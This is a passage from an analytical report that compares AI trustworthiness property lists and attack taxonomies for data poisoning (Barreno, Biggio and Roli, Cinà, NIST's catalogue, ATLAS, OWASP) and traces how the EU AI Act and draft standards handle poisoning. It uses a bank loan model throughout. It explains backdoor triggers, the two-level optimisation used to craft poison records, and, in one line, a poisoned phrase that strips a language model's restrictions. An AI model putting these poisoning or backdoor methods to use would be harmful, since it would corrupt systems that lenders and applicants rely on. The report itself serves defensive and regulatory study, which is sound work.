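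They demonstrate this on mobile phone applications. One dimension is time, which is either synchronous or asynchronous. Another is communication, which is either informational (information flows only to the user) or interactive (it flows both ways). Mobile television is synchronous and informational, so it has one place in the grid.

The definition alone would permit a useless taxonomy, such as one that sorted phone applications by the number of letters in their names. Nickerson and colleagues therefore ask the builder to first choose a "meta-characteristic", a general feature from which all the others must follow, similar to what logicians call a single basis of division. The choice depends on the taxonomy's purpose. Someone classifying computers for buyers who care about processing power will look at memory and processors, while someone studying how people use computers will look at the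 interface. The builder then alternates between examining real objects and reasoning about categories, and stops when a round produces no new dimensions and the other stopping conditions are met.

A useful taxonomy must also be concise, detailed enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, easy to extend, and explanatory. Nickerson and colleagues suggest using five to nine dimensions to keep it concise. They regard all five qualities as necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they concede is a tautology.

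### Testing NIST's seven properties

It isn't obvious what NIST's seven properties classify. If they classify AI systems, each property is a separate yes-or-no dimension, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible profiles. A system can then be both safe and fair, so overlap isn't a problem. But sorting systems this way requires a threshold for each property, and NIST leaves thresholds to human judgment and describes trustworthiness as a spectrum.

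The other possibility is that the objects are concerns, such as "the model might leak an applicant's income", and the seven properties are categories for them. A bank treats the list this way when it assigns each property to a department or files an incident under a heading. The tests are harder to pass on this reading.

The list fails the test of having one basis of division. "Valid and reliable" is about performance, "safe" is about consequences, and "fair" is about how those consequences fall on different people. "Secure" is partly about the cause of problems, because it covers attacks. "Explainable and interpretable" depends on what people can understand, and "accountable and transparent" depends partly on how an organisation behaves. The closest thing to a common basis is that each property reduces the negative risks of AI, but that is too broad to exclude much, since good staff training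 would also reduce them.

The list also fails the test of no overlap, as NIST's own text shows. Confidentiality is part of the definition of a secure system and is also one of the values that guide privacy, so if the model leaks an applicant's income, the leak falls under both security and privacy. NIST also says that accuracy measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data. Poor accuracy for one district is therefore a matter of both validity and fairness. Properties that share a heading aren't separate either, since security "includes resilience" and accountability "presupposes transparency".

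Whether NIST's seven categories provide full coverage depends on which concerns they have to cover. NIST never defines that set, so nobody can show that the categories are complete. The text under the headings addresses many concerns, including human intervention and data provenance, but energy use and the ability to opt out are harder to place. Newman's additions suggest that the categories are incomplete, or at least that some need clearer names.

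The list serves its stated purpose well. NIST wanted a voluntary resource that organisations of any size and in any sector could use to manage risk. The seven headings are easy to remember, and their number falls within the suggested range. Newman extended the list without having to replace it, and Sheh and Stanley are building their profile for critical infrastructure on it. The list therefore succeeds by the standard that a taxonomy is useful if people use it, though that standard is tautological.

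Whether these failures matter depends on how the taxonomy is used. In a checklist, overlap means that two people may check the same thing, which takes some extra time but may catch a mistake. A checklist can also do without a common basis, because people need reminding of very different things. Overlap does more harm when someone uses the categories to count incidents. Suppose several banks suffer the district attack, and each files it under one of the seven properties. One calls it a security incident, another a fairness incident, and a third a validity problem. A regulator who adds up the reports could wrongly conclude that security attacks are rare, because the banks filed the same kind of attack under different properties.

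One possible fix is to record the quality that was lost separately from the cause of the loss, as Avižienis and colleagues do. The banks would then enter "fairness" in one column and "deliberate, through training data" in another, and would no longer have to choose between "secure" and "fair" for the same incident. The drawback would be a less familiar list, without a separate heading for the security team.

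### Objections to property lists

Some critics think that the agreement behind the lists is only verbal, and better headings would not answer them. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* accepts that guidelines largely converge on the same principles, but cites Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 criticism that principles are insufficient for the practical problems AI raises. The strongest evidence that the agreement is only verbal comes from Jobin and colleagues, who reported the convergence but also found that guidelines differ on what a principle means, why it is important, whom or what it applies to, and how to implement it. Under transparency, for example, some guidelines call on organisations to disclose source code, and others call on them to disclose the system's limitations or their investments in AI. The guidelines also hold different parties responsible, including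 developers, designers, institutions and whole industries, and they disagree about whether an AI system could itself be held accountable.

Broad words are a reasonable place to start. People who disagree about source code can still agree that applicants should be informed, and standards bodies can settle the details later. But the details often remain unsettled. Robustness, for example, has a formal international definition and still means different things in different frameworks. Broad words can also conceal conflicts between principles. Jobin and colleagues point out that collecting ever larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. A bank could endorse both principles for years and discover the conflict only when it had to decide whether to buy more records.

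Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, observes that people seem to agree that AI should be trustworthy but are much less clear about what that means. Durán and Pozzi describe philosophers who believe that nobody can trust a machine. If they are right, a list of trustworthy properties rests on a mistake. The older engineering literature offers a more modest definition that avoids this objection. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", which requires no goodwill from the machine. A loan officer who knowingly relies on a model's scores trusts it in this sense.

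That definition justifies including accuracy and reliability more easily than fairness. The bank can depend on a model that mistreats one district, provided that it predicts well overall. The applicants depend on the model too, but many of them don't know that it exists and haven't accepted that dependence. A list that includes fairness therefore needs a reason beyond trustworthiness for protecting them, such as their rights. The word "trustworthy" could even do harm. Jobin and colleagues found a few guidelines that warn against promoting trust in AI because people who trust it may scrutinize its producers less. These objections apply more to the list's title than to the properties on it, which are no less desirable.

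The most cynical explanation of the lists is that organisations publish them to look responsible. Jobin and colleagues report the suspicion that companies use high-level principles to turn social problems into technical ones, or to avoid regulation. Some of their findings fit this explanation. Technical ways of achieving transparency came mostly from the private sector, while proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations. Companies also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. But companies and their alliances issued only 23 of the 84 documents, while governments and intergovernmental bodies, which have less obvious reasons to avoid regulation, issued 26.

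A list of trustworthy AI properties is more than publicity if outsiders can use it to show that its publisher hasn't followed it. Newman defends NIST's framework partly on these grounds. Dozens of its provisions call for documentation, which could help external auditors, and under the framework organisations should stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable. But the framework is voluntary, so a bank can ignore those provisions without breaking any NIST rule. To learn how often that happens, researchers would have to do more than count documents. They would have to compare the conduct of organisations that adopted a list with that of similar organisations that did not.

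## How do attack taxonomies classify data poisoning?

Security researchers have classified attacks on machine learning separately by cause and by effect since at least 2006, when a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published the scheme that most later taxonomies extend.

### Three axes

The group was mainly interested in intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network and sort its traffic into normal activity and intrusions. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, described attacks on such systems along three axes:

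- influence: a causative attack changes the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or studies the learner
- security violation: an integrity attack gets intrusions accepted as normal (false negatives), while an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable
- specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs

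With two options on each of the three axes, the scheme has 2³ = 8 classes. Data poisoning covers the four causative ones.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated the classes with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart, so training on the harmless message makes it let the spam through. In an availability attack, the spammer instead fills spam with words from ordinary mail, and the filter may start to block ordinary mail after training on it.

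Availability has a narrower meaning in the 2010 paper, where it usually involves false positives, which are harmless inputs that the system rejects. If the bank's model is seen as a filter against bad loans, the secret occupation code violates integrity because it gets a bad loan through. The attacks on the baker and on the district violate availability because they make the bank refuse sound applicants. The 100 contradictory records cause errors in both directions, so they fit the broader 2006 definition better.

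The district attack is also hard to place on the third axis, specificity, because a district is much larger than one baker and much smaller than the whole loan market. Barreno and colleagues allow for this by treating each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum.

The axes were meant to help defenders as well as to sort attacks. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularization, a penalty on complicated models, against all four causative classes, but randomization only against the targeted ones. A targeted attack depends on how the model treats one or a few inputs, so a small random shift in the boundary between "approve" and "refuse" can spoil it. The same shift would barely affect an indiscriminate attack. They called these ideas speculative, but the difference between the two defenses shows why a defender might want to know an attack's class.

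### Later additions

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) kept the three axes and added privacy as a third kind of security violation. They also added error specificity, which separates an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer from one who accepts any wrong answer. The distinction makes no difference for the bank's model, which has only two answers. If the bank graded applicants from A to E, an attacker might want the baker to get an E, or might be satisfied with any grade below the right one.

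Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular victim. They warn that some researchers instead use the word for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer.

Biggio and Roli's scheme also covers what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change. The attacker may know the training data, the features (the items in each record), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four is working in a white-box setting, one who knows some of them in a gray-box setting, and one who knows none in a black-box setting. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing, since someone attacking a loan model knows at least that it learned from past loans. The limits on what the attacker can change depend on the application. A disguised malicious program must still run, and an invented borrower must look plausible enough to enter the bank's records.

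Biggio and Roli summarize the main attacks in a grid, sorted by which of the three security violations they cause and whether the attacker controls test data or training data. The grid has no entries for availability attacks through test data or privacy attacks through training data, but researchers have since found examples of both. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which interfere with timely access to a finished model and require only the ability to send it inputs. They also cite work in which poisoning made property inference more effective. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of the bank's borrowers who come from one district.

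*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) focuses on poisoning and classifies it partly by how the victim trains the model. The victim may train from scratch on collected data, fine-tune a pre-trained model, or have an outside firm do all the training. The training method affects which goals are realistic for an attacker. A dishonest firm that trained the bank's model could not make it inaccurate for everyone, because the bank would notice when it tested the model on its own records. The firm could instead plant a backdoor or use sponge poisoning, which slows a model's predictions.

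Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning into three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning violates availability, while targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity. This scheme is simpler than Barreno's, but it merges two of Barreno's axes, so some attacks change category. Barreno and colleagues classified blocking one legitimate message as a targeted availability attack. Cinà and colleagues would classify the equivalent attack on the baker as an integrity attack, because the model still works normally for almost everyone else. They also discuss an attack on algorithmic fairness under availability poisoning, although a model that treats two groups unequally may still be fully usable.

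### The two-level formula

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimization problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the version for an attacker who wants as many errors as possible is:

maximize L(V, w\*) over all Dₚ in Φ

where w\* is the w that minimizes ℒ(D ∪ Dₚ, w)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| D | The genuine training data | The 10,000 real records |
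| Dₚ | The attacker's data | The 100 false records |
| Φ | All the sets of data that the attacker is able to supply | Any 100 records that would pass for real ones |
| D ∪ Dₚ | The two sets combined | The 10,100 records used in training |
| w | The model's parameters | The weights and the constant b |
| ℒ | The quantity that training minimizes | Average error on the training set, sometimes with a penalty for complexity |
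| w\* | The parameters that training produces | The weights of the poisoned model |
| V | Clean data for measuring the damage | Genuine records kept out of training |
| L | The loss, a measure of error | The poisoned model's error on those genuine records |

The first line is the attacker's problem and the second is the bank's. For every set of 100 records the attacker might supply, the bank would train a slightly different model. The attacker works out each model's error on genuine applicants and picks the set that leads to the highest error.

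A simple example shows how the two levels interact. Suppose the model is a single number w, the bank's estimate of the share of loans that default, and 800 of the 10,000 genuine loans defaulted. If training minimizes the average squared error, w\* is the share of defaults in the training set, which is 8% without an attack. When k of the attacker's 100 records are defaults, w\* = (800 + k) / 10,100. The error on genuine loans grows as w\* moves away from 8%. With k = 8, w\* is still exactly 8%, so the false records do no damage. With k = 0 it is 7.9%, and with k = 100 it is 8.9%, so the attacker does the most damage by supplying 100 defaults.

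For a real model, the attacker can't try every possible set of false records. The usual method is to start with some false records and repeatedly adjust them in whatever direction most increases the loss. But each adjustment also changes w\*, because the bank would train on the new records. A common shortcut uses the fact that when training finishes, no small change to the parameters can reduce the training error. Since this must remain true after each adjustment, the attacker can calculate how the parameters will move without retraining from the beginning. Biggio and Roli consider the shortcut impractical for deep networks, which have many more parameters, and describe a method that needs less computation and works backwards through the training procedure.

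The other kinds of poisoning keep the bank's line and change the attacker's. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues replace the first line with:

minimize L(V, w\*) + L(Vₜ, w\*) over all Dₚ in Φ

Vₜ contains the targets, each with the label the attacker wants the model to give it. For the baker, the second term is small when the model predicts a default. The first term is small when the model is accurate for other applicants, which helps the attack pass the bank's test. A backdoor attack uses the same formula, with the trigger added to the inputs in Vₜ.

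The formula connects several parts of the taxonomy. The attacker's goal determines the first line, capability determines Φ, and knowledge determines how accurately the attacker can fill in D and ℒ. An attacker who lacks the bank's records can test false records on a surrogate, which is a similar model trained on similar data, and hope that they also work against the bank. In the one-number example, the attacker needed to know only that most loans are repaid.

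The formula is also more flexible than the named goals. An attacker who wanted to make the model unfair could replace the loss with the difference between two districts' refusal rates, and nobody would first have to classify unfairness as an integrity or availability problem.

### NIST's five dimensions

NIST's attack catalogue (NIST AI 100-2e2025) brings much of this work together. NIST (2025) planned to update it every year. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

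The type of AI system is predictive or generative. The stage is when the attacker acts, which may be long before any harm appears. Someone who poisons the bank's records acts during training, but applicants are harmed only after the bank deploys the model.

For predictive AI, an attacker may aim to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy", which they usually use instead of "confidentiality", to cover both exposing training data, such as an applicant's income, and extracting the model's parameters or design. Parameters and design may be trade secrets but aren't anyone's personal information, so one could reasonably think that extracting them has nothing to do with privacy.

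Attackers of generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. According to Cisco, which employed two of the catalogue's authors, the previous edition already had this category. Misuse doesn't apply to the bank's loan model, because none of the model's possible answers are forbidden.

For predictive AI, the catalogue has six capabilities:

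| Capability | What it means | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes training records | A rival adds 100 false records |
| Model control | The attacker changes the parameters | A supplier alters a weight before delivering the model |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes inputs to the deployed model | An accomplice enters the secret occupation code |
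| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels | The bank's own staff record who repaid |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning algorithm or the software it relies on | A contractor tampers with the training program |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the results | An applicant tries several versions of a form online |

The label limit is an odd member of this list because it restricts the attacker. It is included because of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. Suppose a rival pays people in one district to take out small loans and default. The bank correctly labels all of these loans "not repaid". This is close to clean-label poisoning, although the rival influences the labels indirectly through the borrowers' behaviour. Checking the records against the payment ledger wouldn't reveal the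 attack, because the two would match.

The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge, which is classed as white-box, gray-box or black-box. White-box attacks assume more knowledge than most real attackers have, but they let defenders test a system against the worst case.

### NIST's four classes of poisoning

Within predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. They say that Cinà's framework inspired this division.

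Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, so standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal it. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, was of this kind. It used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions for a small number of chosen inputs. This is easy if the attacker controls the labels, because a few mislabeled records similar to a chosen input are enough. Researchers have therefore mostly studied the harder, clean-label version, in which the attacker does not control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues also count attacks on a whole subpopulation as targeted, so the district attack belongs in this class.

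Backdoor poisoning makes the model respond to a trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and use it later. They say an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code.

Model poisoning changes the model directly. Most examples come from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server instead of pooling their data. If ten banks trained a loan model this way, one dishonest bank could send updates designed to corrupt it. Suppliers can also poison models. In one attack, the attacker adds no false records but manipulates the random choices made during training, which can make the model worse at recognizing chosen classes.

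The table classifies five versions of the loan attack. The system type is predictive in every case.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capabilities | Knowledge | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory records make the model worse for everyone | Training | Availability | Training data control | Little for simple label flipping; the data and the algorithm for the most damaging records | Availability |
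| False defaults resemble the baker | Training | Integrity | Training data control | What the baker's application is likely to contain | Targeted |
| False defaults come from one district | Training | Integrity | Training data control | How the records identify the district | Targeted |
| False records plant an occupation code, and an accomplice enters it | Training and deployment | Integrity | Training and testing data control | A code that no genuine applicant uses | Backdoor |
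| A supplier builds the code into a model it sells, and an accomplice enters it | Training and deployment | Integrity | Model and testing data control | The model and its parameters | Backdoor and model |

The supplier's attack belongs to two classes because the four classes aren't defined by the same criterion. Availability and targeted poisoning differ in how much of the model's behaviour goes wrong, whereas backdoor poisoning is defined by its use of a trigger and model poisoning by the attacker changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that model poisoning can produce either targeted or backdoor attacks. Nickerson and colleagues require every object to have exactly one value on each dimension, so the four classes don't form a proper dimension.

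Even an attack's goal can be hard to classify. Some industrial plants use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems, and they often retrain the detector on recent data because the plant's normal behaviour gradually changes. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under availability poisoning, but in Barreno's scheme, letting a real attack through is the standard example of an integrity violation.

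### Poisoning in NIST's index

The 2025 edition begins with an index that gives most attacks an identifier such as NISTAML.013. In slides about the new edition, Vassilev said the index would let people refer precisely to individual attacks and help companies build products that check compliance. The table shows where poisoning appears in the index and gives only the last three digits of each identifier.

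| Index heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Model poisoning (011), clean-label poisoning (012), data poisoning (013) | Data poisoning (013) |
| Integrity | Clean-label poisoning (012), clean-label backdoor (021), backdoor poisoning (023), targeted poisoning (024), model poisoning (026) | Data poisoning (013), backdoor poisoning (023), targeted poisoning (024) |
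| Privacy | None | Backdoor poisoning (023) |
| Misuse | No such heading | None |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning (051) | Model poisoning (051) |

The index lists some kinds of poisoning under more than one heading, so it is not a tree. Clean-label poisoning appears under two headings in the predictive part, and data poisoning and backdoor poisoning each appear under two in the generative part. The identifiers still look as if they came from a tree, because the second of their three digits matches a heading: 1 for availability, 2 for integrity, 3 for privacy and 5 for the supply chain. Data poisoning has the availability number 013 but also appears under integrity, and backdoor poisoning has the integrity number 023 but also appears under privacy.

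Model poisoning, by contrast, has three identifiers, one for each heading under which it appears. This difference affects counts of incidents by identifier. A backdoor that both corrupts a chatbot's answers and leaks its users' data would count once, as 023. A poisoned model from a supplier could count as 026 because of its effect or as 051 because of its origin, and two companies that suffered the same attack might choose different identifiers.

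The supply-chain heading causes part of this problem because it describes a route of attack, while availability, integrity, privacy and misuse concern the attacker's goals. An attack that comes through a supplier will therefore nearly always belong under at least one other heading.

The index also differs from the text of the catalogue. The text discusses data poisoning of generative models as a supply-chain attack, because developers collect training data from many outside sources, but the index lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks. The text also describes a poisoned phrase that removes a language model's restrictions whenever a user enters it. This sounds like misuse, but the index does not list poisoning under misuse. Under privacy, the index has an entry for "Training Data Attacks" (037), while the passage with that identifier covers training-time attacks in general,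 including data poisoning and model poisoning. Some of this may change, because NIST reported in June 2025, on the web page for the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, that it had found an error on the first page of the index, which contains all the entries for predictive AI.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

Another widely used classification is ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate purposes, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. In 2025, ATLAS listed the technique "Poison Training Data" under both resource development (preparing for an attack) and persistence (keeping a foothold in the system). The attacks on the baker and the district would both use this technique, since the attacker does the same thing in each. ATLAS covers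 the resulting harm under a separate tactic, impact.

This arrangement helps an investigator reconstruct an incident. The investigator can record a technique for each step a rival took, such as obtaining a copy of the bank's data, preparing false records and getting them into the training set. The arrangement is less useful for finding out what the bank has lost, because most of the techniques describe the attacker's steps.

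The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, has a top-ten list of risks for applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition ranks "Data and Model Poisoning" fourth, while the previous edition listed only "Training Data Poisoning". Because the new entry covers both, developers don't have to argue about whether an attacker changed the data or the model. But the supply chain has a separate entry, so a developer who downloads a poisoned model could file the problem under either. OWASP describes data poisoning as an integrity attack, while NIST also lists it under availability and privacy. A top-ten list makes developers aware of a risk quickly, but it isn't designed for recording incidents in detail.

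### Recording overlapping attacks

The supplier's backdoor is a good test of these structures because it involves a model, a trigger and a supply chain. OWASP's list has two plausible entries for it, and NIST's index has at least three. ATLAS can represent it as a series of steps. NIST's dimensions describe it most clearly because the goal, the capabilities and the stage have separate columns, so the bank doesn't have to choose between them.

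The dimensions would work better with two changes. Supply chain should be a value in a column for the attacker's route, next to insiders, purchased data and public submissions, much as Cinà and colleagues record how the victim trained the model. Each goal should also have its own yes-or-no column, so that an attack can violate both integrity and privacy without appearing twice. Four goals give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a regulator could count all the attacks that affected privacy while keeping the total number of attacks correct. The form would be longer, though, and a small lender may not fill it in properly.

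That form would still have no place to record that the district attack was unfair. The entry would be "integrity: yes" for both the district and the baker, because all four goals describe ways to defeat a system's security or its owner's restrictions, and none describes how the harm is distributed among groups of people.

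## Where do trustworthiness frameworks and laws place data poisoning?

Trustworthiness frameworks and laws mostly treat data poisoning as a security problem. But false records are also inaccurate data, and they can make a model unreliable or unfair. The frameworks and laws cover accuracy, reliability and fairness under other headings, often with different rules.

### Frameworks without legal force

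The trustworthiness chapter of NIST's 2023 framework names data poisoning only once, under "secure and resilient", next to adversarial examples and the theft of models or training data. The advice that would most help a bank investigate an attack comes under accountability and transparency, where NIST suggests keeping track of where training data came from and tracing a system's decisions back to subsets of that data. If the baker complained about being refused a loan, these steps could lead the bank to the 100 false defaults.

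The EU group's 2019 guidelines cover data poisoning under two of their seven requirements. Under technical robustness and safety, they list it as an example of an attack that systems should resist. Under privacy and data governance, they warn, without using the word "poisoning", that malicious data can change how a system behaves, particularly if it keeps learning. Covering it under both makes sense because defending against poisoning involves both the people who keep intruders out of a database and the people who check its contents, though each group may assume the other has done the checking.

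ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), has a subsection on data poisoning as one of four AI-specific security threats, along with adversarial attacks, model stealing and threats to hardware. Bias has its own section, and problems with acquiring and preparing data come under the implementation of AI systems.

The document defines security as restricting people to the data they are authorised to access. An intruder who edits the bank's records breaches security under this definition, but the rival who pays borrowers to default does not, because nobody gains access to the data. The rival's attack doesn't damage integrity either, which the document defines as protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets, because the labels are accurate. So an attack can fall under the document's heading for security threats without meeting its definition of a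 security failure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, turns several of these headings into legal duties. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to those that are high-risk. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the bank's loan model would be covered. An ordinary spam filter normally wouldn't be, even if someone had poisoned it. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan model is a provider.

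The EU AI Act addresses data poisoning mainly in Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must have technical solutions to attacks including data poisoning, which tries to manipulate the training data set, and model poisoning, which tries to manipulate pre-trained components used in training. Recital 76, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also gives data poisoning as an example of a cyberattack.

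The Act's description of model poisoning is narrower than the one researchers use. It doesn't clearly cover harmful updates that a dishonest bank might send in federated learning, because an update is neither a training data set nor, on a plain reading, a pre-trained component. The general duty to resist attacks would still apply.

Article 15(5) refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with something that doesn't use AI, such as hand-written rules. For example, the bank could replace its model with a rule that refuses every loan larger than five times the applicant's income. False records of past loans could not change that rule, so the vulnerability to poisoning is AI-specific. The vulnerability to theft is not AI-specific, because a thief could still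 steal the applicants' files.

Poisoning became a cybersecurity matter only when the Commission drafted the Act. According to Nolte and colleagues, the 2019 guidelines placed resilience to attack under technical robustness, and a 2020 Commission white paper still placed it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still describes technical robustness as including resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance, probably because the wording was carried over from the guidelines.

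Robustness now has its own paragraph in the EU AI Act, Article 15(4), which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15(4) covers unintentional causes and Article 15(5) intentional ones. They object that this "artificially splits" an existing EU legal concept, because cybersecurity under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats. This matters in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can also count as evidence of compliance with Article 15.

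The two paragraphs also set different standards. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty on errors is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over attackers. Only Article 15(4), the paragraph on errors, requires organisational measures as well as technical ones. This is odd for poisoning, because some of the best protection against it is organisational. For example, a bank could limit who may edit labels and have a second employee check every import.

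Unlike Nolte and colleagues, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. Recital 27 gives this reading some support. For data poisoning, Nolte and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because Article 15(5) names the attack and connects it with cybersecurity. The disagreement supports the complaint in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that the Act does not specify robustness clearly enough.

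Data quality is covered separately in Article 10, which the European Commission's *Article 10* page shows as amended in 2026. Providers must manage the origin of their data and how they label and clean it. Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Recital 67 makes clear that this includes the labels. Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but a false label is an error even if an attacker added it.

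Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. This could apply to the false defaults from one district if, for instance, most of its residents belonged to an ethnic minority. The Act therefore addresses the unfairness that the attack causes separately from the attack itself, which it names in Article 15.

### When the rules apply

None of these duties applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns AI in products, such as medical devices and toys, that already have their own EU safety laws. According to the law firm Cooley, the original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, and they were pushed back mainly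 because technical standards arrived late.

If a system was already in service before the relevant date, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore keep using a loan model that someone poisoned in 2026 without the model ever having to meet Article 10 or 15.

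The amending regulation leaves Article 15 unchanged but adds another way to comply with part of it. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions in that law. The AI Act treats poisoning as a cybersecurity matter, so this route covers it. The route doesn't cover robustness or data quality, so the provider would still have to deal with accidental errors separately.

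### The technical standards

Articles 10 and 15 set goals and leave most of the detail to technical standards, which the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the plan for these standards. It puts data poisoning under cybersecurity, with separate entries for robustness and data quality, and recommends that work on all three be "tightly coordinated".

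Coordination is necessary because different working groups of the same committee are writing the standards. Working Group 5 drafted the cybersecurity standard, and Working Group 4 is responsible for accuracy and robustness. Data quality appears to belong to Working Group 3, whose convenor, Davenport, presented on Article 10 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC circulated the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282 *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), for comment in May 2026. The draft uses Barreno and colleagues' term "causative attack" as another name for a data poisoning attack, but its definition is broader because it also covers poisoning that doesn't affect training. An example is poisoning the documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, or other data that a system consults while in use.

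Data poisoning and model poisoning have separate clauses, each with the same five steps. The examples in the table are illustrations for the bank, not requirements from the draft.

| Step | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can add or edit training records | Accept pre-trained models only from suppliers the bank has checked |
| Detect | Compare the labels with the payment ledger | Compare the file received with the supplier's digital fingerprint of the original |
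| Respond | Stop using the model and send applications to loan officers | Take the supplier's model out of service and warn the supplier |
| Resolve | Correct or remove the false records and retrain | Replace the component and repeat any training that used it |
| Control | Cap the share of training records that any one source can supply | Have loan officers review large approvals |

The draft defines the control step as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of attacks over time. In the bank's case, a cap on each source would reduce the harm from the next set of false records even if nobody noticed them.

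The draft also has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning. A bank could do this by adding a known number of false records to a copy of the training data, retraining the model and measuring how far its decisions change. The choice of records would matter as much as in a real attack, so a bank that tested only random false labels might pass and still be exposed to the attack on the baker.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may use an alternative and justify it in their documentation. The draft also partly fills the gap that Nolte and colleagues found in Article 15(5), because it covers organisational solutions. However, it lists its recommended organisational controls in an annex that is only informative. Under the draft's principles, the standard does not replace data governance requirements,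 so a bank that followed the whole clause on data poisoning would still have to meet Article 10.

Accuracy and robustness have their own draft standard, prEN 18229-2. DIN, Germany's national standards body, lists it in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) with a publication date of January 2027. The summary in that listing describes a document about transparency, apparently by mistake, so it doesn't indicate whether the draft will settle the meaning of robustness.

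Neither draft appears to have become a finished European standard by early December 2026. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* page still lists the cybersecurity standard under its draft number. Following the standards won't give a provider the presumption of compliance until the final versions are in the Official Journal.

ETSI, another European standards body, has already finished a third standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that it has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, and treats data poisoning as one of the security risks specific to AI. The standard covers systems that rely on deep neural networks, so the bank's logistic regression model would fall outside its scope even though the same 100 records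 could poison it. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, so following ETSI's standard may not satisfy the Act.

### One hundred wrong labels

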